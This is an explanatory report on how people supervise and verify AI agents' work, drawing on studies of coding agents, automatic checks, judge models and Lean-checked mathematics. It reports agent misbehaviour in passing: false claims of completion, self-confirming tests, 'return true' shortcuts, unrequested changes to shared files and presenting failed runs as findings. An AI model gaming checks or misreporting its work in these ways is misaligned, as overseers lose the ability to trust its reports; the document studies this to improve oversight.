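In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students program a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. They randomly assigned students to use either an agent that edited their code directly or a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so the chatbot group had to write or adapt the code themselves. Without advance notice of either step, the students then answered 12 questions about their own code and added new features to it,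 with only the chatbot to help.

The agent group finished the game faster and more accurately, but scored much lower on the questions. They were slightly better at adding features, but only because they had better code to start with. Once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent group did worse. The students knew they understood less, but still preferred the agent.

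Students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let edits through by sending the next prompt. Even those who reviewed file by file scored below the chatbot group's average. The two groups had only seven and six students, and those who reviewed file by file already knew more about web programming.

The experiment used students, a small game and an old model, GPT-4.1, so the effect may differ in size for experienced programmers. The agent group had only five minutes to get used to the chatbot before the second task, which may have held them back. Outside an experiment, they could have used the agent again, but their weaker understanding would still matter if they had to judge whether the agent's new features were right.

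*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) similarly found that people who had mainly taken answers directly from an AI did worse without it afterward. But participants chose how to use the AI, so part of the difference may come from the kind of people who chose to use it that way.

### Four questions about a sales figure

According to the sales director's report, sales rose 14% last year, from €5.0 million to €5.7 million. The company hired two salespeople in the spring, so the figure is believable, and the director is about to ask for a third salesperson.

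But in January the northern office moved to a new order system whose prices include 20% sales tax. The southern office's prices exclude tax, as did both offices' prices the year before. The northern office's sales were €2.5 million before tax, but the agent counted them as €3.0 million. The true total is €5.2 million, and sales rose by only 4%.

Reading the report again won't reveal the mistake, because the addition is correct and the charts match the tables. The director could recheck every order, but four questions would take much less time:

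| Question | Error it can expose | In the sales report |
|---|---|---|
| What did you assume? | A guess that the report doesn't mention | Order values from both offices mean the same thing |
| What did you not check? | A missing step | The agent never compared its total with the accounts |
| What would show that this is wrong? | A wrong result, even if nobody knows the cause | The accounts show a different total for the year |
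| What else did you change? | A side effect outside the report | The agent moved 60 customers to another region in a shared file, which payroll uses to calculate commissions |

Asking what would show that the figure is wrong is especially useful here, because the director can open the accounts, find €5.2 million and know that something is wrong without having heard of the new order system. Asking the agent about its assumptions works only if it noticed making them. When Wen and colleagues removed details from research questions, they found that agents often don't notice.

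Even if the sales figure is right, the director should ask what else changed, because the commissions would still be wrong. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of developers said they had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had asked for.

Specific questions get more useful answers. Asking "Which orders did you leave out, and what were they worth?" should get a list and a total, whereas an agent can just answer yes to "Are you sure?" Asking even four good questions takes time, so it makes more sense for a report that people will use to decide whether to hire someone than for a list of last month's ten largest orders.

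### What an agent's own answer is worth

Suppose the director does ask "Are you sure?" and the agent replies that it has verified the total against the source data. The director can't tell from the reply whether this is true. The agent may have added up the same two files and got €5.7 million again, because the mistake lies in what the files contain. Or the claim may be false, as the developers who often see false claims of completion would suspect.

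An agent's answer is better evidence if the director can check it without relying on the agent. For example, the director can confirm in ten seconds that the northern orders come from a column labeled "amount including tax". A total from the accounts is even stronger evidence because the accounts don't depend on the order files. Having the agent repeat its calculation mainly catches slips in the calculation itself.

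Tests written by the same agent have this weakness too. An agent working from a figure of €3.0 million for northern sales can write a test that confirms that figure, and the test will pass. Some practitioners in Rahman and colleagues' survey complained of shallow tests and overconfident explanations, and one wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." That is a little too strict, because an AI-written test can be good evidence once a person has read it and agrees that it tests the right thing, and reading a short test is often quicker than reading the program.

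An agent's admission of a mistake needs evidence as well. If the director sounds doubtful, the agent may apologize and withdraw a correct figure. The director should ask the agent where the mistake is and check that part of the work before changing anything.

Osmani recommends asking for evidence before starting a review, including a statement of what the change is for, proof that someone has run it, and the test results. Osmani also suggests keeping a record of what the agent was trying to do and which alternatives it rejected. The reviewer can check the work against this record, though it is only useful if it matches what the agent did.

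### Repairing the output, the instruction or the system

For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then had them draw how they supervise. The researchers used the drawings to update Thomas Sheridan's framework for supervising machines such as autopilots and industrial robots. In the new version, a developer plans the work, monitors the agent or waits, and reviews the result. If something is wrong, the developer either teaches the agent with a further prompt or fixes it by hand. Afterward, the developer may update the instruction files and other resources that agents will use next time.

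Sheridan counted checking the result as part of monitoring, but these developers treated it as a separate stage. One said that a plan can't capture everything they want, and that they look for "the gap between my intent and the result" when they review. The participants had seen Sheridan's framework before they drew their own, which may have made the two more alike. Their framework describes how people work but doesn't measure which way works best.

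It does give the sales director three ways to correct the report. The director can *repair the output* by dividing the northern figure by 1.2, which takes a minute. This is the best choice when the mistake is in one place and explaining it would take longer than fixing it. One developer in the study made a change by hand because "it was faster for me", and another, quoted from Reddit, found it less tiring than prompting the agent repeatedly. But if the wrong figure also appears in six charts and a comparison of the two offices, the director has to find and correct every instance.

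The director can instead *repair the instruction* by telling the agent that northern prices include tax and having it redo the report. The new instruction might take two minutes to write and the new report five minutes to check, and this should correct every chart. It is worth doing when the mistake affects the whole result, or when the agent lacked a fact the director could have supplied. A developer in the study said most corrections were of this kind. The new version needs checking too, because the agent may change something that was right. After many corrections in one session, agents can also start building on their own earlier guesses.

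The third option is to *change the system* so that the mistake doesn't recur, for example by having the northern office's system export prices without tax. If this takes two hours, and repairing the instruction takes seven minutes each time, the change saves more time than it took after 18 reports. That is a year and a half for one monthly report, but six weeks if three people each produce a weekly one.

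This calculation assumes that somebody notices the mistake every time. If the director might miss it once and hire a salesperson the company doesn't need, the two hours are worth spending even for an annual report. But changing the export is probably a waste of time if the northern office plans to replace its order system next month.

A quicker change is to add a line about tax to the agent's standing instructions, but the agent may overlook it. A developer quoted by Park and colleagues preferred hooks, pieces of code that the harness runs automatically at a set point, because an agent can ignore written guidance but a hook "fires every time". Another developer, tired of repeating the same review comments, built a program that looks for those problems before anyone submits the code. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology start-up, sorted the company's 45 standing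 corrections to agents by how the company enforces each one. Other teams could do the same to see which of their corrections depend on the agent following a written rule.

Park and colleagues also picked out 1,114 passages about supervising agents from 30 Reddit discussions. Of these, 230 were about updating instructions and other lasting resources, and only 40 were about fixing things by hand. Manual fixes may still be common, since few people would write a post about a one-minute correction.

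It isn't clear how well lasting corrections work. In Newman and colleagues' survey, more respondents said repeated mistakes had become less common than said they had become more common. That could be because teams now write their corrections down, or because models have improved. But one interviewee blocked a change and received a very similar one a month later. The researchers chose most interviewees because they review an unusually large amount of code, so these interviewees may see repeats that others miss.

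### Whether agents still save time after checking

In a 2025 randomized trial, now mainly of historical interest, METR measured the total time tasks took, including prompting and checking. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. When they used it, they mostly worked with the code editor Cursor Pro and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

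Tasks took 19% longer with AI (margin of error 2% to 39%). The developers still believed AI had made them faster, and their estimates were on average 40 percentage points too favorable. This is a reason to be cautious about all self-reported savings, including the lighter workload reported by 83% of developers in Wu and colleagues' survey.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI and the new developers 4% less. The margins of error ran from 38% less to 9% more for the original developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both results were compatible with no effect.

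METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. Those were probably the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. It was also hard to measure how long a task took when a developer worked on something else while the agent was running. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but it can't say by how much, and models have improved considerably since then.

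Better models don't necessarily help everyone who uses them. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed developers over several months. By the end, 82% said they spent less time writing code, but their work had shifted toward verification. Some reported checking more than before, while others had become less cautious. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), a two-day trial at a company, agents did not help engineers complete more tasks, finish them faster or produce solutions that worked better. The researchers considered the engineers' inexperience with agents a major factor. On the second day, code written with agents was closer in quality and readability to code written without them, but mostly not in how well it worked.

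## Automatic checks and agents that review other agents

If an automatic check can show an agent that its work is wrong, the agent can correct it before anyone looks, so a person doesn't have to catch every mistake. The person still has to choose the check and judge whatever passes it.

### How a feedback loop replaces attention

In a feedback loop, an agent acts, observes the result, corrects its work and repeats. The loop can replace a person's attention only if the result doesn't depend on the agent's opinion. For example, when an agent repairs login code and runs the tests, faulty code can fail them however confident the agent is. If the agent only rereads the code and decides it looks right, it learns very little about whether the code works.

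The results also have to reach the agent without a person relaying them. If the tests run overnight and a programmer pastes the emailed results into the conversation the next morning, the agent still has to wait for the programmer.

Suppose half of an agent's attempts at a task are correct. A person who checks every attempt will check two, on average, to find a correct one. Suppose a program checks the attempts first, passing all the correct ones and rejecting nine out of ten incorrect ones. Out of 100 attempts, it passes 50 correct ones and 5 incorrect ones, so the person checks an average of 1.1 attempts for each correct one.

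The same program is much less useful on a hard task. If only 5 attempts in 100 are right, it passes those 5 and about 10 of the 95 wrong ones, so two thirds of what reaches the person is wrong. Someone who has learned to trust the check on easy tasks may not expect this. The calculation treats attempts as independent, but real agents learn from failed attempts, which can lead them either to the right answer or to a wrong answer that the check passes.

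### One bug fix with and without a test

Suppose a company's invoicing program adds 20% tax twice, so a €100 order comes to €144 instead of €120. Credit notes, which the company issues when customers return goods, have the same fault. A programmer asks an agent to fix both. The agent's first attempt changes nothing, its second fixes only the invoices, and its third fixes both.

| Stage | Without a test | With a failing test |
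|---|---|---|
| Request | The programmer describes the fault | The programmer describes the fault and gives the correct totals for an invoice and a credit note |
| First attempt | The programmer makes an invoice, gets €144 and tells the agent | The test gets €144, and the agent tries again |
| Second attempt | The programmer finds that credit notes are still wrong and tells the agent | The test finds that credit notes are still wrong, and the agent tries again |
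| Third attempt | The programmer tries both and accepts the fix | The test passes, and the programmer reviews it and accepts the fix |
| Human interactions | 4 | 2 |

If each interaction takes 4 minutes and switching from other work takes 2, the programmer spends 24 minutes without the test, and 12 minutes plus the time to work out the correct totals with it. The agent also doesn't have to wait for the programmer between attempts when it has the test.

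The test is an acceptance criterion that software can check, so it can only catch faults that its cases cover. If nobody had thought to include credit notes, the agent would have stopped after the second attempt, and the programmer might have released the faulty version. The agent should also run the test before changing anything, because a test that passes while the fault is still there can't show that the fault is gone.

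### What different checks can catch

Feedback can also come from other sources. A type check looks for values of the wrong kind, such as text where a program needs a number. A proof checker confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. Live measurements come from the running product. For example, OpenAI's team had Codex measure how long a service took to start. A second model can also read the work and criticize it.

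| Check | Typical speed | What it covers | How easily work can pass without meeting the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type check | Seconds | The whole program, but only one kind of mistake | Very easily, since a wrong tax rate is still a number |
| Test | Seconds to minutes | The cases somebody thought of | Easily, if the agent can edit the test or write code that handles only those cases |
| Proof checker | Seconds to hours | Every case the formal statement covers | Rarely, unless the statement itself is wrong |
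| Live measurement | Minutes to weeks | Real use, but only what somebody measures | Fairly easily, since a page loads faster without its pictures |
| Second model | Seconds to minutes | Anything a person can describe in words | Fairly easily, if the work looks right |

A proof checker is the hardest automatic check to fool, but few goals can be written in a form it accepts. A second model can judge almost any goal, including "a polite letter to the supplier", but its judgment may also be wrong. Live measurements can reveal problems nobody predicted, though sometimes only after customers have run into them. It therefore makes sense to run the quick mechanical checks first and use a model for what they can't cover.

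### Why one agent builds and another judges

An agent that has worked on something for hours is poorly placed to judge it. Its context window is full of the assumptions and reasoning that led to the result, and a wrong assumption can make a wrong result look right. Martin recommends having a separate model, with its own context window, judge the work against a goal or a list of criteria. The judge criticizes the work and the agent revises it, repeating until the judge finds that it meets the goal or criteria.

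A judge isn't strict just because it is separate from the builder. Martin's slides quote a warning from Anthropic's engineers that models tend to be generous towards model-written text. But the engineers found it much easier to make a separate judge skeptical than to make a builder critical of its own work.

Martin tried this on Parameter Golf, an OpenAI challenge to train a small language model on eight chips in under ten minutes. The agent ran 20 rounds without Martin having to inspect each result and choose the next step. Martin reported strong results but gave no scores. Each training run in this challenge produces a score for the model, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well a judge can assess a report or a design.

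Two similar models may also share blind spots. Suppose a builder makes a serious mistake in 10 out of 100 jobs, and a judge misses one mistake in five. If the judge's misses are unrelated to the builder's weaknesses, two mistakes get through. But if five of the ten come from a blind spot both models share, the judge misses all five plus one of the other five, so six get through.

A judge from a different company may help, although AI companies train their models on much of the same text. It won't help if both models work from the same misleading information, such as the order files behind the sales director's report.

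### A case study from a healthcare practice

Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, examined six months of records from a project that relied on many of these checks. An operator with no formal training in software engineering used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice, covering scheduling, payroll and help with note-taking. She could not have built it alone, and she could not realistically read all the code.

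One agent wrote the code, another reviewed each change in a fresh context, and others audited wider parts of the system. For difficult decisions, the operator asked models from several companies the same question without showing any model the others' answers.

She delegated the coding and much of the technical review, but kept control over anything that would last or affect the practice. Agents could propose lessons for later sessions, but she decided which ones to save. Each change went first to a private copy of the system, where she could try it, and went live only after she approved it. The agents had no access to live data.

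Ferris and Bonilla don't list the faults that the reviewing agents caught, so it is hard to tell how good the reviews were. They do say that once a fault was confirmed, the operator had an agent fix it, look for similar ones and record any lesson worth keeping. She told the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." When a fault led to a new test, the project could recreate the fault on purpose to make sure the test failed.

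The researchers compared the project's accumulated checks with four outside lists of security concerns that nobody had consulted while building the checks. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items. This is encouraging, but the lists are public, so the models may have learned them in training. A check may also fail to catch the problem it was written for.

Several of the project's checks did not work reliably. Some backup monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. One report left checks that returned no result out of its pass rate, so it would have shown 100% if 10 of 100 checks had crashed and the other 90 had passed. In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified a long-running job as failed and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations.

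The operator could try the booking page herself, but she couldn't see whether a backup was usable. For things she couldn't see, she had to know whether each check had run, what it had observed, whether its report included missing results, and how much damage a wrong result could do. Each additional reviewing agent left her less to inspect herself but gave her another source of evidence to judge.

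The study covers one operator and one platform, so it can't show whether this arrangement led to fewer faults than another would have. The operator helped create it, so she may also have viewed it too favorably. The reported failures are more convincing than the successes for that reason, and because the researchers compared her account with project records where they could.

### Code that nobody reads

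StrongDM, which sells software for managing access to computer systems, has gone further by forbidding people on one of its teams to write or review code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes the three-person team, which was founded in July 2025. According to StrongDM, people still define what the system should do, which scenarios it must handle and which constraints matter.

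Ordinary tests weren't enough because agents took shortcuts. An agent could pass a narrow test by writing "return true", which gives the expected answer without doing the work. The team therefore wrote scenarios that follow a user from start to finish, such as a new employee asking for access to a chat program, and often kept them outside the code repository. The team uses a model to judge what share of the runs would probably satisfy the user, and calls this share satisfaction.

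StrongDM's agents also built working copies of six outside services, including Slack and Google Docs, to run thousands of scenarios an hour without overloading the real services. Willison (2026) reports in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* that each copy was meant to work with the popular public software libraries for that service. This gave the copies a standard that the agents had not written themselves.

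Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, found the hidden scenarios fascinating and compared them to aggressive testing by an outside team. But Willison was startled to see unreviewed AI code in security software, and found the approach far less interesting if it requires the spending McCarthy suggests, at least $1,000 a day on AI models for each engineer. That would pay for nearly 17 hours of a person's time at $60 an hour, although the $1,000 covers writing the code as well as checking it.

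Aktagon's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom* (2026) objects that the same technology writes the code and judges it, so both may miss the same faults. A Stanford Law School article with the same main title focuses on responsibility. Existing law assumes that somebody looked at the work, but at StrongDM nobody reviewed the code or built the replicas by hand. StrongDM could reply that people are responsible for the scenarios and constraints they set, but that would be little help to a customer harmed by a fault that no scenario covered.

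Another weakness of the satisfaction measure, at least when a team uses it alone, is that it counts all failures the same. If 999 of 1,000 runs satisfy the user, the score is the same whether the remaining run shows a confusing message or gives a former employee access to the payroll. McCarthy's account includes no fault rates, so it doesn't show how well these checks replace a human reader.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

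Mathematics has much stricter automatic checks than most software, and OpenAI has used them on a large scale. On October 6, 2026, the company released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

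Directing the work therefore took very little human attention. The computing was also fairly cheap. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates it at $100 to $1,000 per result. By OpenAI's count, the manuscripts fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and proved special cases of another 27%.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, mostly to repair proofs and clarify or correct statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that people would probably find more errors.

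About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts did. Lean is good at catching sign errors that break an argument, because it rejects any step that doesn't follow from the previous ones.

Lean was introduced in 2013, but writing proofs for it by hand takes so long that mathematicians rarely did so for new research. The blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) cites a rule of thumb of 40 hours per textbook page. It assumes a page of research takes 20 times as long, which gives 132,800 hours for OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, compared with the 17 hours OpenAI took.

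Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, notes that OpenAI didn't say whether the model behind the October manuscripts worked in a feedback loop with Lean or wrote its proofs first and checked them afterwards. If it used a feedback loop, Lean replaced some of the human attention needed to correct the work, rather than only the final check.

### What a checked proof leaves to people

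The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, which exists because no researcher can verify every result. Lean relieves it by checking the proof, so a person can read the statement of a theorem without reading the proof. When Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it produced 13 million lines in 11 days. Anthropic reports that people wrote no Lean code except the one-line statement of the goal.

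But the formal statement has to match the theorem people intend to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right at first but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed but would reject any proof of it. However, a statement that is true but not the intended theorem, such as one covering only a special case, can have a valid proof.

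The more new definitions a theorem's statement needs, the more a person has to read. One October result shows that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely linked to how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. Its Lean statement takes nine lines and uses a definition from Lean's standard mathematical library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for trickery. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked all the definitions for the sporadic groups.

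Sometimes the code doesn't contain the paper's main result. Xena found this in around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem.

The same gap appears in OpenAI's December papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that Lean checked one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also state that infinitely many such spheres exist, which that theorem does not cover.

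Someone also has to run the check. When Xena's author tried to check the Fermat proof, the computer ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The author saw no reason to expect OpenAI's code to fail such tests, but people had not yet run all of them by mid-November.

Agents can also help compare statements, and in the Fermat project they checked one another's. A mistake in an intermediate statement mattered much less than a mistake in the goal would have, because the full proof of the goal still had to pass Lean's checks. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written Lean versions of research papers, warns that people still need to verify that the statements match the originals.

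People also have to decide whether a result is worth having. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues argue that a Lean proof of a theorem nobody doubted is valuable mainly if mathematicians can build on it. They expect little further use for the 13 million lines of Lean code on Fermat's Last Theorem. A team working on sphere packing in eight dimensions found it easier to throw away a company's AI-written code than to clean it up. But Avigad and Buzzard's group accepts that Lean mattered for Navier–Stokes, where it left little doubt that a solution was correct even though its written proof is mostly incomprehensible.

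People may also learn very little from a correct proof at first. The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. One of them settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and used OpenAI's Astra model to piece together claims scattered through it.

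Aaronson expects mathematicians who understand the new ideas to find further uses for them, some practical. People could leave that work to AI too, but Aaronson wants human understanding to remain central. Moshkovitz thinks the conjecture may have another proof that uses a more natural construction, and looking for it could be worthwhile even though the theorem is no longer in doubt.

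## Whether the limit lies in the model or in the information around it

An open mathematics problem contains everything an agent needs to begin work, and a proof checker can verify the agent's proof. Hardly any office work comes with both the necessary information and an automatic check. Some people who build agents therefore think that the models are already good enough for most users, and that agents would get far more done with the right information and quicker feedback. A company that believes this has reason to spend its next month on documents, connections and checks before it pays for a better model.

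### The argument and who makes it

Alexander Embiricos leads product development for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI Codex head says human typing speed is a bottleneck for AGI* (2025), he said in a December 2025 interview that the speed at which people type and manage multiple prompts is the "current underappreciated limiting factor" in reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that reasons at least as well as people. The interview summary on Lenny's Newsletter likewise says that the real bottleneck to AGI-level productivity "isn't model capability".

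Typing itself is a small part of the job. The operations manager's full request for cleaning up the supplier list is 120 words long, which takes three minutes to type at 40 words a minute. Working out the rules in it took much longer. But Embiricos also pointed out that unless agents validate their own work, "you're still bottlenecked on, like, can you go review all that code?" Review is a more convincing limit than typing. He wants developers to redesign systems so that people don't have to write every prompt and check every result.

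Arcade.dev, which sells software for connecting agents to company systems, claims that "model intelligence is no longer the primary bottleneck" to getting agents into everyday use. It cites an Anthropic survey in which 46% of organizations named integration with existing systems as their top barrier. The survey supports this claim less than it seems to, because a company that can't connect an agent to its database doesn't yet know how well the agent would use the data.

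The full argument has four premises:

1. Models can do more than people use them for.
2. Many of their failures come from missing information or late feedback.
3. Better information and feedback raise output even when the model stays the same.
4. A better model on its own raises output less.

A company can accept the first three claims and still prefer to buy a better model. It has a reason to work on its documents first only if it also accepts that a better model would help less than improving them.

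### Whether models can do more than people ask of them

Agents can often finish work that would take a skilled person a day, and in early 2026 only about one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. These two figures aren't comparable, so they don't show that people use only a small fraction of what agents can do.

METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs, while a turn's length is the time the agent takes. An agent that works ten times as fast as the expert finishes an eight-hour task in 48 minutes, so a 45-minute turn may cover most of a working day for the expert. A better model can make turns shorter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulations in which the model scored 72.6% on a test of computer use at about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

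METR's horizon is also the task length at which an agent fails half the time, whereas Anthropic counts a turn even if it ends in failure. Turn lengths also depend on what people need. For example, a request to rename a column will lead to a short turn with any model.

A better way to look for unused ability is to give agents work that people still do themselves. Epoch AI's test of its own staff's tasks comes close to this. The October round gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong and colleagues removed another task, producing a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually managed it on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. So the researchers found unused ability in only one of about a dozen tasks, at an organization whose staff know the models unusually well.

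Benchmark scores can exaggerate how much of a model's ability goes unused. Mercor, which sells data to AI developers, tested models on its extension of GDPval, a benchmark of work from 44 occupations. Claude Opus 5 scored 85.6% on the public tasks and 62.9% on the extended benchmark. The other four models listed with it dropped 13 to 27 points. The additional tasks may be harder, but a buyer who relied on the public score would still overestimate how well the models do on the extended benchmark.

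Ordinary companies probably leave more ability unused than Epoch does. Axios' *Companies struggle to scale AI tools* (2026) reported a survey in which about 90% of respondents had adopted general chatbots, but fitting AI into existing work was going more slowly. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* found that 57% of organizations used agents for multi-stage work, but only 16% used them for processes that crossed teams or ran from end to end. Executives interviewed in Peck's *AI's anti-change agents* (2026) said most companies hadn't figured out what to do after giving workers AI tools. The premise is therefore plausible for many companies, but low use alone doesn't prove it, because some may have tried a harder task and found that the agent couldn't do it.

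### How many failures come from missing information

Two experiments on clarifying questions give a rough estimate of the share of failures that come from missing information. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' test, full bug reports raised the success rate from 23.7% to 43.8%, so missing information explains about a quarter of the failures with incomplete reports. In Li and colleagues' test on freelance jobs, full requirements raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate from 6% without questions to 75%, so missing information explains almost three quarters of the failures.

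Both teams chose tasks and requests in which important information was missing, so neither share applies to office work in general. But the difference between the two shares suggests that the premise can be largely true of one kind of work and largely false of another.

In some failures in Epoch AI's test, the agent had the information it needed. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. In another, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment.

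No model met Epoch's employee standard in the November round, which again gave little support to the view that models are already good enough. Hong reports that two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. But in research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. That preference limits how much an agent can gain from reviewing itself, since more rounds of feedback won't help if the reviewer prefers the worse version.

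But a failure can result from both missing information and poor judgment. A colleague glancing at GPT-6 Astra's experiment could have asked why a fifth of the runs were empty. A program that stops the experiment whenever more than 5% of runs return nothing could also have caught the problem. The failure shows poor judgment by the model, but earlier feedback would probably have prevented it.

Such a program is easy to write once somebody has thought of it. But Mollick, who had early access to the model, thinks its remaining weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors and have become harder to describe (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). If so, they will be harder to prevent with instructions and automatic checks. Companies seem to be looking for people who can make up for these weaknesses. Wilmers and colleagues report that hiring managers at Anthropic increasingly emphasize autonomy and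 judgment over technical expertise.

### Changing the surroundings or the model

Researchers need to keep the model the same and change the information and feedback it gets to test whether those help, and do the reverse to test whether a better model helps. The table lists comparisons of both kinds, mostly from experiments designed to answer other questions.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
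|---|---|---|
| The agent could run code | GPT-6 Astra, 27 company questions with stated rules | From 8 correct to 24 |
| The agent could run code | GPT-6 Astra, 24 attempts at questions with hidden facts | From 13 correct to 12 |
| People prepared written skills | Each model and harness, 87 tasks | 16.6 points higher on average |
| The agent had full requirements instead of asking questions | GPT-5.6 Luna, freelance jobs | From 49% to 75% |
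| GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Luna | Freelance jobs, with questions allowed | From 49% to 67% |

Changing the harness or the information can help a lot. The ability to run code tripled GPT-6 Astra's score on one set of questions, but it did not improve the score on another. Instruction files had little effect on success in the experiments that tested them. So a change raises output when it supplies something the agent needed and lacked, and a company usually has to try the change to find out whether it does.

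A better setup can't make up for every skill a model lacks. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* discusses a test made up of multimedia projects that take people several days. The first evaluations probably understated what the models could do, but even after testers improved the setup, the top scores among those models, which are now out of date, stayed below 5%.

Published comparisons of models can also hide differences in the harness. MindStudio reports that OpenAI's launch chart for GPT-6 Astra included a 99.9% score on a reasoning test. OpenAI got that score with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between steps, but tested the older models on the chart under less favorable conditions. Some of the difference in scores may therefore come from the adapter rather than the model.

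In the table, full requirements raised Luna's success by 26 points, while replacing Luna with Astra raised it by 18, which seems to support the claim that a better model helps less. For a client who is short of time, however, the better model is by far the cheaper improvement. Astra cost about $5.30 more per job than Luna, which is roughly the cost of five minutes of a client's time at $60 an hour. Few clients could write down every requirement for a $4,000 piece of software in five extra minutes.

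Better models can save human attention in other ways. At Anthropic, employees intervened less often as Claude's success rate rose, though their instructions and tools may also have improved. When an agent has complete information and a reliable way to check its work, as it does for many open mathematics problems, a better model may be the only thing that helps. OpenAI got most of its October manuscripts from a single prompt each.

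Which model is better may also depend on the test. In Epoch's November round, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so a company comparing them by that index would have seen almost no reason to choose one over the other.

### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

*TasteVal* (2026), by Jaffe and Sherburn, is the cleanest comparison of decision makers working in the same conditions with the same tools. It tests research taste, the ability to choose useful experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a person or a model makes these decisions while a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiments.

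Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with research experience directly related to their tasks. Before starting, each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours studying the field and wrote a short literature review. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same limits on computing and time. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

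Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Because the coding agent never changed, this is strong evidence against the claim that improving only the model has little effect. It also concerns deciding what to try next, which people often expect to keep doing themselves.

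The experts may have been at a disadvantage, since they had to put their ideas into words for a Claude model and read its replies, while Opus 5.5 was directing another version of Claude. They may also have been used to AI help that the rules didn't allow. The tasks also came with a goal, and choosing experiments to reach a given goal is a different skill from choosing the goal. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that models still have gaps in choosing goals.

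*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a much less impressive result on InnovationEval, which tests whether models can invent a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they have never seen. The technique they had to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. At best, the models achieved 15% of this method's improvement, despite running experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

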